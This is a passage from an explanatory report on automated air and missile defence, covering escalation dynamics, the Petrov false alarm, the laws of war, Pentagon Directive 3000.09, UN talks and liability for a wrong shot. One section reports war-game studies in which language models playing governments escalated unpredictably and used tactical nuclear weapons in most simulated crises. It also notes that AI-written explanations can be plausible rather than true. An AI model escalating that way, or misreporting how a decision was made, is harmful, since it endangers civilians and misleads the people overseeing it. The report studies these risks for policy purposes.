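If an attack does 10 points of damage, the reply does six, the next attack does four, the next reply does three, and the exchange settles at two points each. The damage falls because each extra point a side suffers adds less than one point to its reply. It never reaches zero because each side does one point of damage even after suffering none. The researchers found this pattern in the real data and called it incomplete deterrence. If a defence led one side to do only 0.5 points of damage after suffering none, the exchange would settle at about 1.3 points from that side and 1.7 from the other, so both populations would be safer.

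Whether Iron Dome had such an effect is uncertain, because Berman and colleagues reached opposite conclusions in two versions of their paper. In the April 2024 draft, they found that large Israeli military operations made Gazan responses less violent but Iron Dome did not. In the version that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued later, they concluded that missile defence did make Gazan responses less aggressive, as their theory predicted. Both versions used data from the same period, so the finding probably depends on how the researchers built the model. It also concerns how armed groups in Gaza behaved, which leaves open whether Israel took more risks.

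### Does protection encourage risk-taking?

Safety measures sometimes lead people to take more risks, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. According to Schanzer's *Assessing Israel's Iron Dome Missile Defense System*, Iron Dome was partly meant to have a similar effect, by letting Israel carry out operations with less fear of retaliation. This does not necessarily make war more likely, because a government that can attack a rocket launcher without exposing its towns may also feel less need to occupy the surrounding territory.

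Effective air defence can also lead a country to neglect the threat behind the attacks. *The Iron Dome Kept Israel Safe and Therein Lies Its Danger* (Mosaic, 2023) quotes an essay by an Israeli writer, who argues that years of intercepted rockets persuaded the country that Hamas could do little harm. On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people. Iron Dome could not have stopped them, but it may have made Israel more willing to tolerate the threat than to try to end it. This is only one plausible cause of Israel's failure to prevent the attack. Israeli officials had also misread Hamas's intentions and relied too much on sensors along the fence.

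Better air defence does not seem to make voters much calmer either. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, found in survey and natural experiments that people respond hawkishly to threats even when improved defences protect them from physical harm. One case was Israel after the introduction of Iron Dome. If this is right, air defence may give leaders who want to hold back more time, but not necessarily public support for restraint.

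### Iran and Israel, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, after an Israeli strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel's military said it and its partners had intercepted 99% of them. The attack killed nobody, and Israel responded with a small strike on an air defence site near Isfahan. This is probably the best example of a defence helping to contain a conflict. A hundred missile hits on Israeli cities would have made such a limited response politically very difficult.

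The 99% figure overstates how well the defence worked against ballistic missiles, because it included slow drones. *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) examines the ballistic missiles that Iran fired in April and October 2024. According to a summary of the article, Israel intercepted about 80% to 85% of them, helped by its small size and by the missiles' conventional warheads and lack of decoys. At that rate, 27 to 36 out of 180 missiles get through. A country can absorb that many conventional warheads, many of them landing on an airbase, and choose a moderate response, but it could not if the warheads were nuclear.

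After Iran's attack in October, Israel struck harder, hitting air defences and missile factories. In June 2025 it began a 12-day campaign against Iran's nuclear sites and armed forces. Iran replied with some 500 ballistic missiles, which killed about 30 people in Israel. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war.

Those who think that protection encourages risk-taking can point to this sequence. Each time, Israel had evidence that it could survive Iran's missiles, and its next operation was bigger. But by late 2024 Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and it had destroyed much of Iran's own air defence, which made an attack easier whether or not Israel could intercept the missiles fired in return. Israel also regarded Iran's nuclear programme as urgent. Missile defence was probably one condition for the attacks of 2025 and 2026,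 since leaders would have hesitated more if they had expected ten times as many hits, but there is no way to test this.

A government that is running low on interceptors may also feel pressure to destroy enemy launchers before it runs out, and an enemy that knows this may keep firing to exhaust the supply.

### From a false track to retaliation

The effects described so far are the same whether a person or a machine fires. Automatic fire adds a danger of its own if it turns a technical error into an attack that another government believes is deliberate. Several things have to go wrong in turn. First, a sensor must produce a false track, or the software must mislabel a real one. The track must then meet the conditions for automatic fire, and the weapon must hit something that belongs to another state. Finally, that state's leaders must order retaliation, either because they conclude that the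 shot was intended or because they decide they have to answer it anyway.

Suppose that in a tense month along a border there are 20 badly mislabelled tracks, that 5% of them meet the firing conditions, that half of those shots hit an aircraft, and that 20% of such losses lead to retaliation:

20 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

That is one retaliatory strike in ten such months. If a person had to approve each shot and stopped half of the wrong ones, it would be one in 20. If instead the two governments had a reliable hotline, and a quick explanation cut the chance of retaliation from 20% to 5%, it would be one in 40. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that approving shots is only one of the ways people can prevent a war.

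A defensive weapon can do little to escalate a conflict by itself, because it only destroys what flies towards it. The danger is far greater if the same network also automatically orders strikes on a missile's apparent launch point. Radars routinely calculate launch points, so engineers could easily pass them to strike weapons. If both sides did this, a false radar track could cause one side's system to launch a real attack. The other side's system would correctly detect that attack and strike back, without any person on either side having decided to attack. Keeping automatic interception separate from automatic counterattack is therefore at least as important as requiring human approval for each interceptor launch.

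Explaining a mistake also takes longer if nobody knows why the machine fired. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns that when software cues interceptors automatically, a rival has to judge American intentions from a process that is hard to reconstruct even from the inside. The article proposes that such systems record what they observed and how confident they were, which options they considered and how they scored them, and the software version. A government could use those records to show within hours that a shot was an error, when its apology might otherwise sound like an excuse. An enemy could still suspect that someone had forged the records.

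### A drone, a crewed aircraft and a space launch

The danger also depends on what the weapon hits.

| Object destroyed by mistake | Immediate loss | Why the owner might retaliate | What works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Money and intelligence | To protect future flights | Nobody has died, so there is time to talk |
| Crewed aircraft | Lives, and perhaps prisoners | Public anger and the need to rescue the crew | Apology, compensation, a shared wish to avoid war |
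| Rocket carrying a satellite | A costly satellite, or astronauts | The shot may look like the start of an attack on its missiles | Advance notice of the launch |

In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In November 2015 a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border, and one of its crew died. Russia imposed economic sanctions and moved long-range air defence missiles to Syria, but did not attack Turkey. The United States and Russia showed this restraint even though both shots were deliberate. Iran also did not openly retaliate for Flight 655, although many Iranians believed that the crew of the *Vincennes* had known they were firing at an airliner.

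In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg gave groups of military and security professionals the same crisis but varied whether the enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Groups that lost a crewed aircraft chose more forceful responses. But governments send drones where they would not risk a pilot, which can make incidents more frequent. An automatic weapon near a border may therefore produce more incidents with drones, each less dangerous than one with a crewed aircraft.

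A space launch is the most worrying case for Golden Dome. In January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The rocket fell far from Russia and the alarm ended.

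Russia could wait those few minutes because it only had to decide whether to retaliate. An interceptor in orbit has to hit a rising rocket within about three minutes of launch, when the rocket's destination may still be unclear. If a US interceptor destroyed a Chinese satellite launcher over Chinese territory, Chinese leaders might reasonably wonder whether the United States was testing its ability to stop Chinese missiles or had begun a war. Lamb and Grego think that such a defence would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. Advance notice of launches would help, but governments do not agree on it. In August 2026, 41 states led by the United States asked for warning of ballistic missile launches. China called this political theatre and Russia asked for a detailed explanation, according to the Russian news site RuNews24.

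### War games with fast machines

Nobody has seen two automated defences face each other in a nuclear crisis, so researchers use war games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes one held at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the US military. Players represented China, the United States and American allies in Asia in a future crisis, with forces that included many autonomous systems. They could choose how much those systems did without human approval. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

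The players also switched to more autonomous modes to signal resolve. With the adjustable automation that Guetlein has described for Golden Dome, a commander might switch to automatic to guard against a surprise attack, and the other side might think the commander was preparing to strike first. But this was a single game, and its rules determined what the machines could do and how fast, so it shows one way escalation can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

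Other researchers have let language models play the governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries over 14 turns, with each country choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models, each playing all eight countries in its own simulations, and every model sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them.

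These results are a good reason to keep language models away from decisions about retaliation. They are much less relevant to air defence, where software chooses between firing at a track and leaving it alone. A model in a game also loses nothing if a city is destroyed, and the written scenario may prompt it to produce a dramatic ending.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile. The system then reported four more. Its computers rated the warning as highly reliable. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very tense.

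Petrov told headquarters that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike was unlikely to begin with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and had been rushed into service, and that ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket motors.

Petrov said afterwards that the chances had seemed about even, but the evidence for an attack was weaker than that. Suppose that even in that tense autumn the odds of an attack on any one night were 1 to 100,000, that the satellites would certainly have detected one, and that they gave a serious false alarm once a year. The alarm then multiplies the odds by 365:

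1/100,000 × 365 ≈ 1/274

That is a probability of about 0.4%, before allowing for the strangely small number of missiles. A program could have done this calculation, but only if its designers had known the rate of false alarms and thought to treat an attack with only five missiles as suspicious. Unlike the software, Petrov had a general idea of how a war would start and little trust in the equipment.

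Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though he is often said to have prevented a nuclear war alone. If he had reported an attack, the report would have gone to senior officers and political leaders, who might also have doubted it or waited for radar confirmation. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and Petrov's judgement spared them that decision.

The case is a stronger argument for keeping people in charge of retaliation than for making them approve interceptors. If an automatic defence had received the same false warning, it would have fired at five missiles that did not exist, and its interceptors would have fallen back to Earth without hitting anything. A 0.4% chance that an attack is real justifies firing a few interceptors to protect a city, but it comes nowhere near justifying a nuclear attack. Delay also matters less for retaliation, because missiles on submarines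 can still be fired the next day, whereas a defender who waits a few minutes can no longer intercept anything.

The difference shrinks when the interceptor could hit something real or look like an attack. The Patriot that killed Nathan White was also fired at a missile that did not exist, and it hit his aircraft. American interceptors launched from Alaska at a North Korean missile would fly towards Russia, and Russian radar crews would have only minutes to decide whether they were under attack. A Russian officer might then need to doubt the warning, as Petrov did, even though this time the launch would be real.

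## Law, military policy and responsibility for a wrong shot

The laws of war apply to defensive fire as well as to offensive strikes. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty containing the main rules on targeting, defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts most of its basic targeting rules as binding custom.

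Three rules matter most here. Distinction means aiming only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. These rules bind people, so somebody has to make the judgements, either at the time of the shot or beforehand for a whole class of shots, though none of the rules requires a person to press the button.

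### A missile, a drone over a city and an unidentified aircraft

A missile flying towards a warship is a military object with nobody on board, and destroying it brings an obvious advantage. Over open sea, the debris is unlikely to hurt anyone. The legal assessment is the same for nearly every such missile, so a commander can reasonably decide in advance that the ship may fire at all of them. The remaining risk is that the object is not a missile, as with the British Tornado in 2003. The duty to verify therefore applies mainly to the software's criteria and to how the crew has tested them.

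An armed drone over a city is also a lawful target, but the debris has to land somewhere. Suppose that hitting it now kills an average of 0.5 people on the ground, while hitting it 20 seconds later, over a river, kills 0.1. The chance of a hit falls from 80% to 60% if the defence waits. The best choice depends on where the drone is going:

| Where the drone will hit | Deaths if the defence fires now | Deaths if it waits for the river | Deaths if it does not fire |
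|---|---|---|---|
| Block of flats (4 deaths expected) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Nearly empty warehouse (0.3 deaths expected) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Firing at once saves the most lives if the drone is heading for the flats, but is worse than doing nothing if it is heading for the warehouse. Software can make this comparison if it has a map of where people are, but the map may not show that a concert has filled the park below. The law also doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, so a person has to choose the values the software uses. Lawyers disagree about whether the proportionality rule protects a defender's own population, but human rights law does protect it.

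An unidentified aircraft is the hardest case for automatic fire because no one has yet established whether it is a lawful target. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people whose status is in doubt count as civilians. An aircraft that fails to answer an IFF signal may be an airliner or a friendly jet with broken equipment. Verifying the target may mean calling the pilot, checking flight plans or asking another ship, and a program that treats a missing reply as hostile does none of this. The law is stricter in peacetime, when the Chicago Convention on civil aviation requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, subject to their right of self-defence.

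A commander could forbid automatic fire at anything slow enough to be carrying people. That would protect airliners, but enemy bombers also carry people and are lawful targets, so the defence would respond to them somewhat more slowly.

A lawful shot may still be unwise. Shooting down a surveillance drone near a tense border, for example, might be lawful but start a crisis. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. In automatic mode, people have to answer both questions beforehand.

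### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, stresses that US policy does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

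The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it rewrote the text. The flexibility is somewhat useful because the same policy has to cover a ship's gun with five seconds to fire and a drone defence with 20 minutes. But it also makes a breach hard to prove, since almost any arrangement is appropriate to some situation.

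The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so Patriot counts when it runs in automatic mode under its crew's supervision. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces start using them.

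Much of air defence is exempt from this senior review. The exemption covers a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement.
- It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people.
- It provides local defence against attempted time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

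A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The Department of Defense's 2023 text allows the weapon to be somewhere other than the base or ship it protects, which the 2012 text did not provide for. This suits modern networked defence, but a distant crew may know less about local air traffic.

Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review. Officials must record why the exemption applies, and commanders may not use the weapon outside the exemption's conditions without senior approval. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no number.

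Two of the conditions are less clear than they look. An aircraft is equipment even when a pilot is flying it, so on an ordinary reading the exemption could cover automatic fire at a crewed aircraft. An operator must also be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and it is doubtful that anyone could do so with a gun that can destroy its target in a few seconds.

Golden Dome would probably fall at least partly outside the exemption. An orbiting interceptor that fires at a missile over another continent is hard to describe as local defence, and a city is not a military installation. A fully automatic mode would then need senior approval, or a waiver from the deputy defence secretary for urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Pentagon to give notice of such waivers.

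### The unfinished revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a revised text by early December. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems, but does not specify what should happen to the air defence exemption.

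The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty revision could weaken testing and endanger American troops and allies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons could run autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine tells crews to use them that way. The difference between the two may be small, since a new order could bring back Patriot's unused automatic mode without changing the software.

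Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would keep the phrase about human judgment and require a way to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

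Written rules also need people to enforce them. The Senate draft gives an important role to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. In October a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines (Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that defence secretary Pete Hegseth is trying to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons. Faster approval could have helped an outpost like Tower 22, which had no weapon to shoot a drone down, but it leaves less time to find out which friendly aircraft a new weapon would mistake for a drone.

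Rules for weapons may also not cover the software that supplies their targeting data. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a program which fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This would close a gap in cases where crews approve every shot but rely on software to identify the target.

### British, Russian and Chinese policy

Britain's position is close to the American one but more explicit about air defence. In a 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepted that people can provide that involvement by setting a weapon's limits beforehand. Its example was a warship whose defences might have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react.

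Russia and China publish little about how their crews use automatic modes, so their diplomatic papers are the main public evidence. Russia says that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. It has also argued against putting existing highly automated systems in a special category requiring urgent restrictions.

China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. The characteristics it lists include being impossible to stop once started and being able to expand their own abilities by learning. An air defence gun with an off switch would fall outside this definition. China could therefore support such a ban without giving up any air defence system now known to be in service.

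### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group in Geneva has been drafting possible elements of an agreement. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 describe an autonomous weapon as one that identifies or selects a target and engages it without human intervention. A Patriot battery or a Phalanx gun in automatic mode fits that description, which applies to defensive and offensive weapons alike.

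The drafts would ban only those weapons fitting the description that cannot comply with the laws of war, and would place conditions on the rest. The group had already agreed in 2023 on measures such as limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. A ship's gun that fires only at fast incoming objects for a short time can meet such limits fairly easily, but they would be much harder to meet for a regional network that stays on automatic for weeks.

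The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. The treaty would let other autonomous weapons fire only at objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. An incoming missile over open sea meets both conditions, and an enemy bomber in empty airspace might. Automatic fire beneath a civilian air route would fail the second condition, even if the software were usually right.

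More than 120 states, including Austria, Brazil and the Philippines, support a binding treaty. They argue that existing law relies on human judgement without clearly requiring it, that nobody may be accountable for a machine's mistake, and that states will abandon voluntary promises in an arms race. The United States, Russia, India and Israel have opposed a binding treaty. They argue, among other things, that the laws of war already cover every weapon, that the definitions are not settled, and that automation can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate.

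In September 2025, 42 states declared that the Geneva draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. In November, 156 states voted for a resolution on the subject in a committee of the UN General Assembly, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. The Geneva group works by consensus and had to report to a review conference in November 2026, where any one state could block a mandate to negotiate.

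Hardly any government proposes to ban automatic fire at missiles, so the dispute over air defence is mostly about whether limits should be binding and who checks them. Bode and Watts see a danger in this consensus, arguing that decades of using such weapons have created an unspoken norm that a minimal human role is acceptable, and that this norm could weaken any standard the diplomats write. They are most concerned about weapons that copy the automation of air defence without its narrow limits on targets.

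### Who answers for one wrong shot

Suppose a base has switched its guns to automatic against drones, and they shoot down a rescue helicopter, killing four people. Five parties had some part in the shot:

| Who | What they did | What would make them blameworthy | Their likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Did not stop the gun | Saw evidence of a helicopter and ignored it | Had three seconds and only a "hostile" label |
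| Commander | Switched on automatic mode | Knew that rescue flights were expected | Had a specific warning of an attack |
| Approving official | Accepted the weapon for use | Knew that the tests included no helicopters | The tests met the written standard |
| Developer | Built the classifier | Hid a known fault | Disclosed the fault, and the military accepted it |
| State | Owned and used the weapon | Its forces broke the law | The mistake was reasonable |

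The people involved are unlikely to be criminally liable. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and nobody here intended to hit a rescue crew. Some international judgments have accepted recklessness as sufficient for similar crimes, and that standard might cover a commander who knew that the gun could not recognise helicopters and left it on. Ordinary carelessness is more often a matter for military discipline. Command responsibility also fits the case badly, because it applies to commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a gun cannot commit a crime. The commander can still be responsible for deciding to switch the gun on.

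The operator is the easiest person to blame because they were the last person who could have stopped the shot. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest the machine takes the blame for the whole system. The Army board that recommended reprimanding the tactical director after Nathan White's death came close to placing blame this way. After Flight 752, an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the Tor launcher to ten years in prison and nine other people to much shorter terms.

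Courts can also hold people responsible who did not fire the weapon themselves. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for helping to shoot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. They had helped to obtain and position the missile launcher but did not fire it. The court held that they had no right to take part in the fighting, so ordinary murder law applied even if the crew had meant to hit a military aircraft. Regular soldiers usually have immunity for lawful acts of war, so the case is a limited precedent for an official or officer in a national army.

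US law gives developers strong protection from liability. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor is generally not liable for a design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had worked on the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

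A developer can refuse in advance to allow certain uses of its technology. The AI company Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons because its chief executive considered them "simply not reliable enough", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under the president's June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on. If the military takes that ability away from the developer, it also takes on more of the responsibility for how the weapon behaves.

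The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and it cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming the software. But if the mistake was reasonable, the state may not have broken the laws of war, and the victims' families may then receive compensation only if the state chooses to pay it. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims of Flight 655, without admitting liability.

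Governments could agree to compensate victims of wrong automatic shots without anyone having to prove fault. Under a similar rule in a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight. That rule might already cover parts of an orbital interceptor that fall on another country. Extending it to all automatic air defence would compensate foreign victims faster and give governments a financial reason to test their weapons carefully, but it would not identify the person who made the mistake.

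### What decision records can prove

Identifying that person takes evidence. The Space Review proposes that military contracts require decision records covering what the system observed, the options it scored and the software version. Companies would have to demonstrate these records before the military accepted the system. They would also have to record the authority under which the system acted. In the helicopter case, this would show who had switched on automatic mode and whether that permission had expired.

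The article warns against relying on a second AI model to explain the decision afterwards, since this produces a plausible account rather than a true one. A replay is more reliable. Engineers can run the same version of the software on the recorded data to see whether it decides to fire again, then change one item at a time. If adding a valid IFF reply stops it from firing, the missing reply was decisive. Otherwise, they have to look elsewhere, perhaps at the classifier. The replay requires the exact settings as well as the software version.

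Track data is easy to store. A system that follows 200 tracks and saves 500 bytes about each one every second produces 8.6 gigabytes a day, which fits on a cheap memory card. But investigators cannot tell from track data alone whether a track was real. In White's case, they would have needed the radar's raw signals to decide whether the apparent missile was interference or the jet itself. If a radar produces 100 megabytes of raw data a second, a day's worth is 8.6 terabytes. A battery could overwrite all but the latest hour, about 360 gigabytes, and save that hour permanently whenever the weapon fires.

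Even perfect data would leave some questions unanswered. A record can show that the operator had a warning on the screen for four seconds, but not whether the operator understood it. It may not explain why a learned classifier gave the helicopter a 97% chance of being a drone. If the record shows that the software worked as designed, investigators have to examine the decisions of the people who chose and approved the design.

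Outsiders also have to trust the record of a shot. Soon after each shot, a government could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. This would expose later tampering, but not data that was false from the start. Armed forces would probably keep the record itself secret, because an enemy would learn from it how to avoid or deceive the weapon. A court or a victim's family might therefore know that the record exists but be unable to read it.

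Records of one wrong shot can help to prevent the next if the right people see them in time. The Senate draft would create a shared repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such a repository, the Patriot units in Kuwait might have learned of the false tracks in Jordan before the 2003 war.
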